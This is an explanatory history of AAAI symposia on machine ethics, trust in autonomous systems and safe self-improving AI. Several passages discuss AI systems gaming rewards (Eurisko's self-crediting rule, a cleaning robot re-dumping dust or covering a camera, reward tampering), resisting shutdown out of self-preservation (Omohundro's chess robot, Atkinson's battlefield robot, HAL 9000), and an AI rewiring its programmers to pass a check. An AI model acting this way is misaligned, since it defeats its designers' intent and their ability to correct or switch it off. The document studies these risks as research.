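# AAAI symposia on trust, machine ethics and AI safety, 2013 to 2021

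## The symposium format and the 2005 meeting on machine ethics

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), called the American Association for Artificial Intelligence until 2007, is a scientific society of AI researchers. Besides a large annual conference, it has for many years held two series of small research meetings, one in spring at Stanford University and one in fall in Arlington, Virginia. Between 2013 and 2021, several of these symposia dealt with machines that act on their own for some time: when people should rely on them, how to give safe motives to an AI that improves itself, whether a machine may deceive, and how to put ethical principles into practice. Much of the ethical side of that discussion goes back to the 2005 Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics, which was still a point of reference at a 2021 symposium.

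### How a symposium works

AAAI leaves the topics largely to researchers. Organisers, preferably three or more at different institutions, submit a proposal of two to five pages that lists interested colleagues. A committee picks about eight proposals, and the symposia run side by side at one site for two and a half days. In March 2013, for example, AAAI ran a symposium on trust and autonomous systems at the same time as meetings on lifelong machine learning and on "shikakeology", the design of triggers that change people's behaviour. Each participant attends only one symposium, but the groups mix at a reception and hear highlights of one another's work at a plenary session on the second evening.

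AAAI keeps the symposia small on purpose. Its call for spring 2018 proposals set a target of 40 to 60 people, and its call for fall 2019 set a target of about 40. Both calls also excluded topics that already had a yearly conference or workshop, because the series exists to help new communities form. The programme is therefore meant for topics without an established venue, and a topic may disappear from it because it has gained its own conference.

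Organisers welcome speculative work and work in progress alongside finished papers, so a symposium paper may present anything from a tested program to a tentative argument. Through 2018, AAAI collected the papers in technical reports, and the organisers wrote a short review of each meeting for *AI Magazine*. The last spring report, which AAAI (2018) issued only online, covers seven symposia. Since 2019 the organisers of each symposium have had to provide the proceedings themselves, according to Robophilosophy's *AI and Society*, a post on a robot-ethics website. The calls for proposals are consistent with this. The fall 2019 call asked organisers to collect papers for "possible publication", and the spring 2021 call dropped the technical reports and made the magazine review compulsory. The later record is therefore less uniform and relies more on summaries by the people who ran the meetings.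 The spring series continues in the same format, and Robophilosophy's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium Series* (2025) gave the next dates as April 2026, in Burlingame, California.

### What the 2005 meeting meant by machine ethics

The computer scientists Michael Anderson and Chris Armen and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson edited the papers of the 2005 symposium. The contents list from AAAI (2005) has nineteen papers and a preface. The organisers described machine ethics as the study of how machines behave towards their users and other machines, and of how to build acceptable behaviour into them. They distinguished it from computer ethics, which deals with what people do with computers, including hacking, privacy and the ownership of software.

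In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, Susan Leigh Anderson considers an engineer who follows a sound ethical principle and builds a machine that physically cannot exceed a safe speed. She classes this as computer ethics, not machine ethics, because the engineer did all the ethical thinking. In her view, machine ethics begins when the machine has principles of its own to apply, or has examples with correct answers and a way of learning principles from them. She takes the ability to judge a dilemma nobody has shown it before as the sign that a machine has reached this point. The Andersons kept the same distinction in their later book, *Machine Ethics*, which contrasts ethics for machines with ethics for the people who use them.

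The philosopher James Moor gave the field its terms for different kinds of ethical agent, which he sets out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in Philosophy Now. Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences. An implicit ethical agent reacts automatically in ways its designers chose for ethical reasons, like a cash machine built to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles or rules to the situation at hand. Moor reserves the last category, full ethical agents, for beings with consciousness and free will, such as adult humans.

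The Andersons wanted explicit agents mainly because a machine with a principle can cite it when a person asks why it acted as it did. Such a machine can also apply the principle in situations its programmers did not foresee. They did not think this required consciousness or free will, which in their view matter for holding an agent responsible but not for whether it did the right thing and can explain why. A critic could reply that a machine can recite a principle without understanding it, but the recital may be enough for the Andersons' practical purpose.

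### Rules, cases, proofs and a neural network

The papers differed on where a machine's ethics should come from. Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit divided the options into top-down approaches, in which programmers start from a theory and make the machine apply it, and bottom-up approaches, in which acceptable behaviour is supposed to develop from examples or experience.

Tom Powers explored a top-down approach based on Kant's ethics. The machine would take a maxim (a personal rule of action), suppose that everyone followed it, and classify the action as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It would then check the result against the maxims it already had. This is a problem when an old maxim and a new one contradict each other, because coming first is a poor reason to keep the old one.

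Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello also began from rules, but they wanted proofs. They used Athena, a software framework for building and checking proofs, to encode a version of deontic logic, the branch of logic that handles obligation and permission. The philosopher John Horty had designed this version for reasoning about what agents ought to do. In a follow-up, *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) stated that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. The proof can be translated into English, so the user gets the reasons along with the action. The method guarantees only that the robot follows the chosen code, even if that code is bad.

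Others started from cases, including Bruce McLaren, who had written two programs of this kind. Truth-Teller compares two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth and lists the reasons that they share or that apply more strongly in one. SIROCCO takes a new problem in engineering ethics and retrieves the stored cases and principles that bear on it. It found relevant material but did worse than an ethics review board on the same task. McLaren deliberately did not have either program make decisions. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki relied less on experts. They proposed that a household robot search the web for how people usually behave and what they think of that behavior, and then follow the majority. Moral opinions are easy to collect this way, but people may well expect a robot in their home to meet a higher standard than typical web content does.

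Marcello Guarini trained a small neural network on cases of killing and allowing to die. Each case included a motive and a consequence, and was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The trained network classified new cases plausibly, which seemed to support particularism, the view that moral judgement can do without general principles. Guarini concluded more cautiously that, unless its designer picked the training cases perfectly, an agent must also be able to question them. That kind of revision seems to require principles, for instance to identify the relevant difference between two similar cases.

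### Adding up pleasure, and weighing duties

The Andersons and Armen began with the theory that looks easiest to compute. Hedonistic act utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. In its full form their calculation for each action is:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over each person affected.

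Their program, JEREMY, used a simpler version, which *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes. For each person, the user enters a rough amount of pleasure, from 2 (very pleasurable) to −2 (very displeasurable), and its likelihood, but not its duration. The program converts the likelihood to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies it by the amount of pleasure, and adds up the products for each action. It then recommends the action with the highest total.

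In an invented example, a host is choosing between a loud party and a quiet dinner, and the choice affects the host, one guest and a neighbour who works early shifts.

| | Party | Dinner |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Guest | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 |
| Neighbour | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Net pleasure | 2.2 | 1.6 |

JEREMY would recommend the party. But suppose the calculation included duration, and every effect lasted one day except the neighbour's lost sleep, which took three days to recover. The neighbour's entry would become −2 × 3 × 0.5 = −3.0, the party's total would fall to 0.2, and the dinner would win with 1.6. Leaving out duration can therefore change the recommendation, at least when one person's suffering lasts longer than everyone else's enjoyment.

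Anderson and colleagues argue that an ideal program of this type could follow the theory better than people do, because it calculates strictly, is impartial and can consider every option. This is fair for the arithmetic, but the numbers still come from a user who may not be impartial. Their own objection was that the theory could approve of killing one person to save five, which most ethicists think is wrong.

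They turned instead to W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher who held that we have several duties at once: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve ourselves. Each is a *prima facie* duty, one that binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case and left that to intuition, which lets people rationalise whatever they already wanted to do.

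With MedEthEx, the team tried to supply the method for one medical dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Each action is scored from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction) on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. In one training case, a patient's long-held religious beliefs lead him to refuse an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life. Accepting his refusal scores −2 on avoiding harm, since he will probably die, and +2 on autonomy, since the choice is fully his own. The ethicists judged that the health worker should accept the refusal.

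Adding up the scores would not reliably give that answer. If trying again earns +2 for preventing severe harm and −1 for pressing the patient, its total on those two duties is 1, compared with 0 for accepting the refusal. The team also rejected fixed weights for the duties as too crude. They used inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. From four cases, plus the same four with the actions swapped, the program learned a rule that covered the rest of the 18 possible cases. Roughly, the rule was to challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm or a serious loss of benefit.

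The result is neat, but the problem was very small, with one type of dilemma and two possible actions. The correct answers came from two bioethicists' published views and from the team's own ethicist. As its developers said, the method can learn only where experts already agree.

MedEthEx gives advice and leaves the decision to a person. Susan Anderson thought the field should start with advisers like this, partly because they can leave disputed cases to people. Her deeper reason was that a machine acting on ethical principles has to determine whether its own interests matter morally, and nobody knew how to settle that. For the same reason she rejected the best-known rules for robots, Isaac Asimov's Three Laws, which require a robot to avoid harming humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. In Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", bullies order the robot Andrew to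 take himself apart, and the laws require him to obey and forbid him to hurt them in self-defence. She argued that if a being like Andrew has moral standing, the laws make him a slave.

### Hibbard's objection

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, complained in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics* that every paper about implementation except Guarini's worked in terms of logic, and that none considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour brings it reward. He regarded reinforcement learning as the essence of intelligence. He argued that a mind that learns from reward builds its own model of the world, and that this model is liable to override any ethics that programmers have written in as logic. He concluded that the ethics has to go into the rewards. Hibbard had a stake in the criticism because the symposium had rejected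 his own paper, though the organisers invited him to present a poster.

The papers on AAAI's list support his claim about reinforcement learning, at least judging by their titles, none of which mentions it or reward. His claim about logic is too strong. JEREMY does arithmetic, Rzepka and Araki's paper has "Statistics" in its title, and *The Utilibot Project* concerns a mobile robot based on utilitarianism. MedEthEx, which JEREMY's developers were already building, doesn't fit his contrast neatly either, because the program learned its logical rule from examples. A narrower complaint would be fair, since hardly anyone at the meeting treated ethics as a question of what goals a learning machine has.

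Hibbard also objected that the symposium had ignored what intelligent machines might do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work. He credited one paper, Bringsjord's, with raising such issues, but it did so only to rebut the computer scientist Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous technologies. The paper titles give Hibbard's objection some support. Their topics include moral status, legal status and social robots, but none mentions work or political power.

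The rejected paper, *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005), proposed instead that machines more intelligent than people should be rewarded for the long-term happiness of all humans, with most weight on the least happy. It also called for a broad public movement to press governments to regulate machine motives. Critics had already told Hibbard that a machine rewarded for expressions of human happiness would fill the world with smiling dolls. He called this absurd, because a superintelligent machine would recognise human happiness better than we do. This does not answer the objection, because a machine could tell dolls from people and still make dolls if they were enough to trigger the reward.

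## Trust between people and autonomous machines, 2013 to 2021

After the 2005 symposium on how a machine should decide what to do, a second line of AAAI meetings dealt with when people should rely on a machine's decisions. It grew out of a March 2012 symposium on teams of people, robots and other machines. The chairs of the 2012 symposium included William Lawless, of Paine College in Georgia, and Donald Sofge, a computer scientist at the US Naval Research Laboratory. The meeting ended with an open discussion of trust between humans and machines (Alani, An and colleagues, 2012, *Reports of the AAAI 2012 Spring Symposia*). Lawless and Sofge made that the topic of their next symposium.

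### Why the military wanted "certifiable trust"

A 2010 US Air Force report named "certifiable trust in autonomous systems" as the greatest technological barrier to getting the benefits of autonomy. Certifying a system means convincing an authority, with evidence, that it will always behave as intended. *Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) explains why this is hard for a machine that makes its own decisions. Aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always give the same output for the same input, and software that learns does not. Nobody can test every situation such a machine might meet. Aircraft certifiers also rely on a human pilot to handle whatever the tests missed, but a machine designed to operate without a pilot lacks that safeguard.

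The phrase is also odd because testing is supposed to remove risk, while trust, as Lyons and colleagues define it, is a willingness to accept risk from someone you can't fully monitor. They propose that the machine should show its testers and users its goals, limits and reasoning, and that these people should then train with it in many scenarios. This would probably help users judge the machine, but it would not give certifiers the guarantee they used to have, because the scenarios are only a sample.

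### The 2013 symposium

Sofge and Lawless chaired the March 2013 symposium, Trust and Autonomous Systems, with Geert-Jan Kruijff of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. They asked how to measure trust, whether measures of trust between people carry over to machines, and how a machine could come to trust a person. In their preface to the symposium papers, they pointed out that trust means different things for different machines. For an aircraft's flight control, it may mean meeting strict engineering criteria, including provable stability. With a humanoid robot, trust depends on whether the robot and the human interpret each other's words and gestures correctly. To trust a self-driving car, passengers need it to handle ordinary traffic as well as emergencies such as a child running into the street or an engine fire.

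These differences affect what could count as evidence. An engineer can prove something about the flight controller without asking a pilot, but showing that a humanoid robot and its partner understand each other requires examining more than the robot. Evidence based on a list of unusual road events will always be incomplete, because no such list can cover them all.

In *Autonomous Agents and Human Interpersonal Trust* (2013), David Atkinson and Micah Clark of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition proposed to work out the signals and beliefs people use to judge whether to trust each other, and to build machines that use them. They chose this approach, which they called the "human social interface", because people already treat machines as social beings. They considered beliefs about the other party's competence and predictability the most important. Others concern its integrity,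 goodwill and openness, and the risk involved.

In Atkinson and Clark's interviews, astronauts said that safety and predictability were the key to trusting Robonaut, NASA's humanoid assistant, but its developers said that dressing the robot in a spacesuit had turned the astronauts' distrust into trust. The suit was no evidence that the robot worked. Atkinson and Clark warned that social shortcuts that serve people well with each other could mislead them about machines. They wanted only signals that reflect the machine's real state, and called the alternative "dangerous and deceptive puppetry". But they also planned experiments on how social signals could make a machine seem benevolent, and it is hard to say what honest evidence of benevolence a machine could give. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson later objected to speaking of trust in machines at all.

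Ososky, Schuster and colleagues (2013), at the University of Central Florida, were more cautious about the analogy. In *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams*, they argued that designers should aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the robot can do, rather than as much trust as possible. People who trust a robot too much misuse it, and those who trust it too little leave it idle when it could help. The paper cites a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" his robot.

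Ososky and colleagues argued that calibration depends on the user's mental model, meaning their picture of what the robot can and can't do. People form this picture quickly and from poor evidence. In one experiment they cite, participants assumed that a robot speaking Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one speaking English. A more accurate picture can make even an unreliable robot useful. This mattered in 2013 because a review they cite found that ground robots in the field ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures. They concluded that a robot need not be perfect if it fails in ways people can predict, and that users should hear about its limits beforehand. They also separated trust in a robot's ability from trust in its intentions. Robonaut's spacesuit could plausibly raise both kinds of trust without improving the robot's ability or intentions.

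### Two operators and 24 robots

In *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013) used data from a simulated search and rescue to study how much harm miscalibrated trust does. Pairs of operators watched the cameras of 24 robots searching a building for 34 victims. A planning program steered the robots, but an operator could take over any of them by hand. Each pair did three 25-minute trials, with the same building maps but the victims in new places.

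Operators spent more time on manual control in later trials. Many said afterwards that the planner could not be trusted, because robots kept returning to places they had already searched and left others unexplored. The researchers then divided the trials into three groups by how often operators took over. Operators found significantly fewer victims in the group with the fewest takeovers than in the other two. Those who took over most often did no better than the middle group, and they felt more rushed.

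Some distrust seems to have helped, up to a point. The evidence is weak because Gao and colleagues inferred trust from the takeovers and the interviews instead of measuring it directly. Operators may have taken over more in later trials because they had learned the building, and those who rarely intervened may simply have been less skilled.

The team built a computer model of the process. In the model, an operator's trust gradually moves towards the ratio between the rate at which the robots are finding victims and the rate the operator expected. Lower trust leads to more takeovers, which help the search, but each one helps less once the operator's workload passes about 70%. To reproduce the three groups, the researchers changed only the starting level of trust and the time constant, which sets how slowly trust adjusts.

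| Takeovers | Starting trust | Time constant | Error in final number of victims found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 95% | 90 minutes | 0.4% |
| Medium | 60% | 60 minutes | 1.7% |
| Many | 15% | 30 minutes | 2.3% |

To see what these values imply, suppose that the robots find victims at half the expected rate throughout, so calibrated trust would be 50%, and that trust approaches this level exponentially. An operator who starts at 95% would still be at 50 + 45 × e^(−25/90), or about 84%, when the trial ends. One who starts at 15% would reach only about 35%. On this model, what people believe beforehand matters more than what they see during a single mission, which supports Ososky's advice to warn them in advance.

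Gao and colleagues chose the trust values to fit the same groups that the model then reproduced, so the small errors in the last column are less impressive than they look. The match means that differences in trust could explain the results, but something else might too. The model also reproduced the number of victims found much better than the number of takeovers, which trust is supposed to drive. For the group with few takeovers, it explained only 20% of the variation over time, though the researchers argue that there was little variation to explain.

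### Following a robot to the exit

Another 2013 paper, *Building and Maintaining Trust Between Humans and Guidance Robots in an Emergency*, by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, was motivated by the worry that people would trust a robot too little. It stud

ies robots that lead people out of a burning building, and defines trust as a belief that another agent will act in a way that reduces one's own risk. In its example, an evacuee loses 5 points by ignoring the robot and searching for an exit alone, none by following a robot that leads the way out, and 20 by following one that doesn't.

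With these numbers, following the robot makes sense only if it has more than a 75% chance of getting the person out, because a 25% risk of losing 20 points is as bad, on average, as searching alone. Fifteen volunteers had earlier gone through seven simulated evacuations each, with and without a robot. Everyone followed the robot in the first scenario, before they had seen how well it performed. Some noticed that it was passing nearer exits, and one thought it was trying to deceive him. The researchers noted that the simulation was simple and not very stressful, so it may not predict what people do in a real fire.

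Most of the paper is about persuading reluctant evacuees to trust the robot, for instance by making it look like official fire equipment, since people tend to obey a uniform. Only one short subsection covers excessive trust, which became the main concern after the same team's later experiments. Lawless, Mittu and colleagues (2017) report in *Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence*, a book that followed two of the later symposia, that people in simulated emergencies followed a robot's guidance regardless of how it had performed before. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, told the Georgia Tech Research Institute that the more important question might now be how to stop people from trusting such robots too much. People evidently trust a robot that looks like an authority even when its performance doesn't justify it, much as they trusted Robonaut because of its spacesuit.

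### Lawless's theory of interdependence

Lawless's larger ambition for the series was a mathematical theory of teams, whether their members were people, robots or both. He built it on interdependence, meaning that each member's results depend on what the others do. Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with the elk of Yellowstone National Park. These elk change their behaviour because wolves might be near, an effect missing from a simple predator model in which a wolf either eats an elk or doesn't. The elk take a bite or two, look up and move on, which gives young aspens a chance to grow. You could not predict the aspens' growth by studying elk and wolves separately and adding up the results.

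*Autonomous Human Machine Teams*, a later paper in the same line of work, notes that a 2021 report from the US National Academies also held that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' performances. That claim is hard to dispute, but the theory goes much further. In the two-page paper *Trust and Interdependence in Controlling Multi-Agent Multi-Tasking Autonomous Teams*, Lawless and Sofge (2013) divide problems into two classes. When a problem has a known procedure, cooperation is efficient and keeps a team stable. Unsolved problems need competition between opposing views, which produces new information but also uncertainty and conflict. They infer that open debate benefits society, and conjecture that democracies solve problems better than autocracies.

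The mathematics comes from quantum mechanics. Lawless and Sofge represent the two sides of a debate as A and B and write [A, B] = iC, where [A, B] means AB − BA, the difference between multiplying in one order and in the other. In physics, A and B are measurable quantities, and a formula of this kind limits how precisely both can be known at once. In the debate, C is a gap in the audience's knowledge of reality. The paper gives no way to measure A, B or C in an actual debate, so the formula yields no number that anyone could check.

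Lawless and Sofge also offered no data. They cited other people's work on bees, markets and organisations, and said that existing results appear to fit their expectations. Their conjecture about democracies is testable in principle, but democracies also differ from autocracies in wealth, education and much else. A better test would give similar teams both solved and unsolved problems, have some teams decide by majority and others by consensus, and compare the results. This would test Lawless's claim at the 2012 meeting that majority rule is far better than consensus.

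In their book, Mittu and colleagues still called interdependence an unsolved problem, both mathematically and conceptually. By then the theory also used terms from thermodynamics. For the 2015 and 2016 meetings, the organisers asked whether the most efficient societies are those that produce the most entropy, a measure of disorder, and named Cuba, North Korea and Palestine as social systems that had not evolved. They gave no measure of evolution or of a society's entropy. The idea that teams need to be studied as teams is sound, but it does not depend on the thermodynamics or on the claims about these societies.

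### Machines that learn, and new ways to fail

The 2014 symposium was about robust intelligence, roughly the ability to cope with a changing and unpredictable world. Wagner and Jennifer Burke, of Boeing, joined Lawless and Sofge as chairs. The chairs expected machines that learn and adapt to be more robust, and people to trust them more as a result. Satyandra Gupta, of the National Science Foundation, doubted that people would trust them more. According to Jain, Jiang and colleagues (2014), in *Reports of the 2014 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, he said that researchers use machine learning to make systems robust, while military leaders tend to avoid machines that learn because they don't trust them.

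Gupta's remark was an observation, not a study, but the leaders' attitude seems reasonable given the certification rules. A machine that adapts after its tests differs somewhat from the version that passed them. It may be more reliable on average but harder to predict, and Ososky and colleagues had argued that people need predictability to calibrate their trust.

In 2015 the series turned to cyber threats. Ranjeev Mittu, who headed a branch of the Naval Research Laboratory's information technology division and had been a keynote speaker the year before, organised the meeting with Gavin Taylor of the US Naval Academy, Sofge and Lawless. Atkinson (2015) argued there, in *Emerging Cyber-Security Issues of Autonomy and the Psychopathology of Intelligent Machines*, that autonomous machines can fail in ways that other automation cannot. Such a machine has to choose what to do next with limited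 time, information and computing power, so it relies on rules of thumb about where to direct its attention. Atkinson suspected that these rules are the main source of the new faults, and that an attacker could exploit them.

Atkinson used HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as an example of a conflict between a machine's explicit goal and an assumed background policy. HAL has a secret mission and a standing policy of protecting the crew. When the two conflict, it relaxes the policy and kills the crew. Atkinson argued that a real planning program could miss such a conflict if nobody had modelled the relevant cause and effect or if the program stopped searching too soon. He also described a rescue or battlefield robot with a built-in goal of preserving itself. If that goal outranked a command to shut down, the robot could ignore the command without being self-aware in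 any sense.

Atkinson offered these as plausible mechanisms. He did not demonstrate an attack or show how often such faults occur, and he said the idea began as a bit of fun with fictional robots. His diagnosis is still more specific than most talk of robots running amok, because it locates the fault in ordinary features of planning software. But it is in some tension with his criticism of "ill-informed" efforts to constrain a machine's behaviour from outside. He argued that a machine's main strength is its ability to act in ways nobody anticipated, which a certifier would regard as the problem.

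AAAI's fall symposia covered other aspects of trust. AI for Human-Robot Interaction first met in 2014 and was still meeting in 2022. In 2015, one symposium dealt with machine deception and another with machine self-confidence, which is a machine's own estimate of how well it can do a task. A machine that reported this estimate would give users the kind of warning that Ososky and colleagues recommended. But the estimate has to be accurate, and one of the faults Atkinson describes is that a machine near the limit of its competence may be too sure of its conclusions because it has too little experience to correct them.

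### When should a machine overrule a person?

Most of these discussions assumed that the machine was the partner likely to fail, but the 2016 symposium, organised by the same four people, was about human error and how AI could reduce it. The organisers asked whether and how AI should step in when people go wrong. One of their examples was the Germanwings crash of 2015, in which a co-pilot deliberately brought down an airliner with 150 people aboard. They also noted that airline pilots opposed handing their jobs to AI, even after several such losses.

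Judging by their titles, the papers in AAAI's *AI and the Mitigation of Human Error* hardly addressed the question of machines overruling people. The titles refer to decision support, network security and the theory of teams, and none mentions overruling anyone. Balachandran and Atkins (2016) gave a more concrete answer at AAAI's main conference that year. *An Autonomous Override System to Prevent Airborne Loss of Control* describes software that compares the consequences of doing nothing with those of taking control from the pilot. The comparison is based on the state of the aircraft, the weather and the pilot's behaviour, and the software updates it as conditions change.

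This turns a vague question into one that a computer can handle, but someone still has to decide how bad a wrongful override is compared with a crash that an override would have prevented. The machine also needs accurate data. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. With bad data, a rule meant to stop a suicidal co-pilot could let the machine overrule a competent one. *The role of AI in detecting and mitigating human errors* (Gursel, Madadi and Coble, 2025) reviews systems that safety-critical industries are using or testing for this purpose.

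### From context to systems engineering

After 2016 the series moved away from trust as a subject of its own. The 2017 symposium was about whether a computer can work out the context of a situation, and the 2020 symposium covered AI and systems engineering, the discipline of designing complex systems as wholes. Trust was again the first topic listed for a 2022 symposium, *Putting AI in the Critical Loop*, followed by the ethics of deploying human-machine teams. The list also included "bidirectional trust", so the 2013 question of how a machine could come to trust a person was still open.

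Calibration remains a problem outside the laboratory too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, examined over-reliance on automation in Tesla's driver assistance, in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and in US Army and Navy air defence. It found that over-reliance can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that keeping a human in the loop does not prevent every accident. The 2013 papers had mostly looked for a remedy in the robot's design or the user's understanding of it. Kahn and colleagues add that over-reliance is more likely when the goals of the organisation deploying the system don't match its rules for using the technology.

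## Safe motives, deception and moral agency, 2014 to 2016

While Lawless and others studied when people should rely on machines, three more AAAI symposia addressed the ethical questions left over from 2005. One in March 2014 covered how to give safe motives to an AI that rewrites itself. Another in November 2015 covered machines that deceive, and a third in March 2016 covered the obligations that machines and people might have to each other.

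### A self with emotions it cannot edit

Mark Waser, of the Digital Wisdom Institute, chaired the 2014 symposium. It aimed to reach safe, human-level intelligence through a seed AI, one that starts from a modest design and repeatedly improves itself. Waser wanted designs that people could build. The call for papers, *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems & Self-Improvement*, favoured systems that begin with some structure and discouraged arguments about conscious experience.

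Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, blamed AI's slow progress on researchers building problem solvers instead of selves. In his view, an ordinary program has only the purposes that people read into it, so it breaks down in situations they did not plan for. A self would have its own purposes and would be dangerous if they were bad. As a safeguard, Waser proposed moral emotions that the system could not modify. He noted that people can't switch off guilt or shame either, and that these emotions often restrain them when they could reason their way to an excuse.

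His best evidence was Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their worth. One rule soon had nearly the highest possible score, and at first Lenat could not see why. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. The rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he finally set aside a small part that the rest of the program could not change.

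Waser based the content of his protected emotions on the work of the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who holds that morality serves to restrain selfishness and make cooperative life possible. An action's moral score would measure how much it helps or hinders others in pursuing goals that almost everyone needs, such as survival and self-improvement. Waser also wanted a rule that no self should wish to be without equals. He gave no formula for the score and no worked example. A protected core also preserves its designer's mistakes.

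Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whom Waser had criticised for comparing AIs to sociopaths, gave an invited talk on the second day. In *Stanford AAAI Talk*, Omohundro (2014) argued that even a chess robot with a simplistic goal would behave antisocially. For instance, it cannot win games while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. He proposed starting with limited systems that people can mathematically prove are safe, then using them to design more powerful ones in a series of safe steps. He acknowledged that such proofs were possible only for a very limited class of systems.

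Jain and colleagues report that most participants, with "notable exceptions", thought the field was not yet ready to attempt a complete safe self-improving system. They also report that all participants agreed it was critically important to reach that point in good time.

### Why rewards get harder to design

Hibbard had complained in 2005 that nobody at the machine ethics symposium considered reinforcement learning. Daniel Dewey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took up the subject in *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*. Dewey (2014) argued that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and more difficult. Early researchers could ignore the problem and concentrate on making systems good at reaching any goal.

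A reward that works for a simple robot can fail when the robot gains new abilities. Suppose a designer gives a cleaning robot one point for each gram of dust it sucks up. In a room with 20 grams of dust, a simple robot can earn at most 20 points, and it has to clean the room to get them. If the robot gains an arm that can open its dust bag, it could tip out the dust and suck it up again, reaching 100 points after five rounds. The designer might instead give points when a camera detects no dust, but this would fail once the robot learned to cover the lens. A more general robot also meets more situations that the designer never considered, and a more autonomous one has fewer people watching it.

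Later work supports Dewey on the difficulty of designing rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the reward for a simulated walking figure, which combines points for survival and forward movement with a penalty for effort. Even for this task, experts have to translate a vague aim into numbers, and a poor translation can lead to reward hacking, in which the system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Designers no longer have to write every reward by hand, because another AI model can supply it, but the result then depends on how well that model judges.

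*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a more extreme failure called reward tampering. In reinforcement learning theory, the source of the reward is outside the world in which the system acts. For a general AI agent, however, the computer that stores the reward is part of that world, so the agent could take control of it. An agent that never had the chance to do this in training might still work out later where its rewards came from. Eurisko's self-crediting rule was an early, harmless case of something similar.

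### The nanny and the dopamine drip

Richard Loosemore, of Wells College in New York State, thought that many warnings about AI motives made no sense. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) is named after the idea that a machine told to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip. Loosemore also quoted a version from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. In that version, a superintelligence finds it easier to rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars than to build a world they would enjoy.

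Loosemore argued that an AI clever enough to overpower humanity would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because some of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the drip was a gross misreading of their instruction, that would be strong evidence of a mistake, and the AI could carry on only by treating its own conclusion as beyond question. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". In his view, no coherent system could hold to the doctrine while knowing that it makes errors, so the AI would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe.

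The reply is that an AI can understand what people meant without being motivated by it. A tax lawyer may know what a legislature intended by a rule and still use the loophole, because the client is paying for a smaller tax bill. Similarly, the AI could agree that its programmers never wanted the drip and made a mistake in writing its goal. This knowledge changes its behaviour only if the goal gives some weight to what they intended. Doubting its own reasoning would make the AI less certain how to maximise happiness as its code defines it, but wouldn't change the definition.

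Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI had already made much the same point against Hibbard, in a 2011 paper that Loosemore quotes. Yudkowsky wrote that people who expect the AI to correct its instructions imagine a ghost in the machine that reads the code and decides to do the right thing. Loosemore answered that this needs only some extra code to check the AI's goals against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky thought such a check was a very good idea but feared that an AI might satisfy it by rewiring the programmers' brains until they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that must ask before acting would rewire anyone without asking first.

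That is a fair question if the check comes before every action and nothing can outweigh it. But then the AI's safety depends on somebody designing the check correctly, rather than on the AI's intelligence. The programmers also have to put the check into the seed AI before any superintelligence exists that could explain to them what they really meant. So Loosemore's conclusion that even the worst-designed AI would repair itself does not follow, though the reply doesn't show that the drip is likely.

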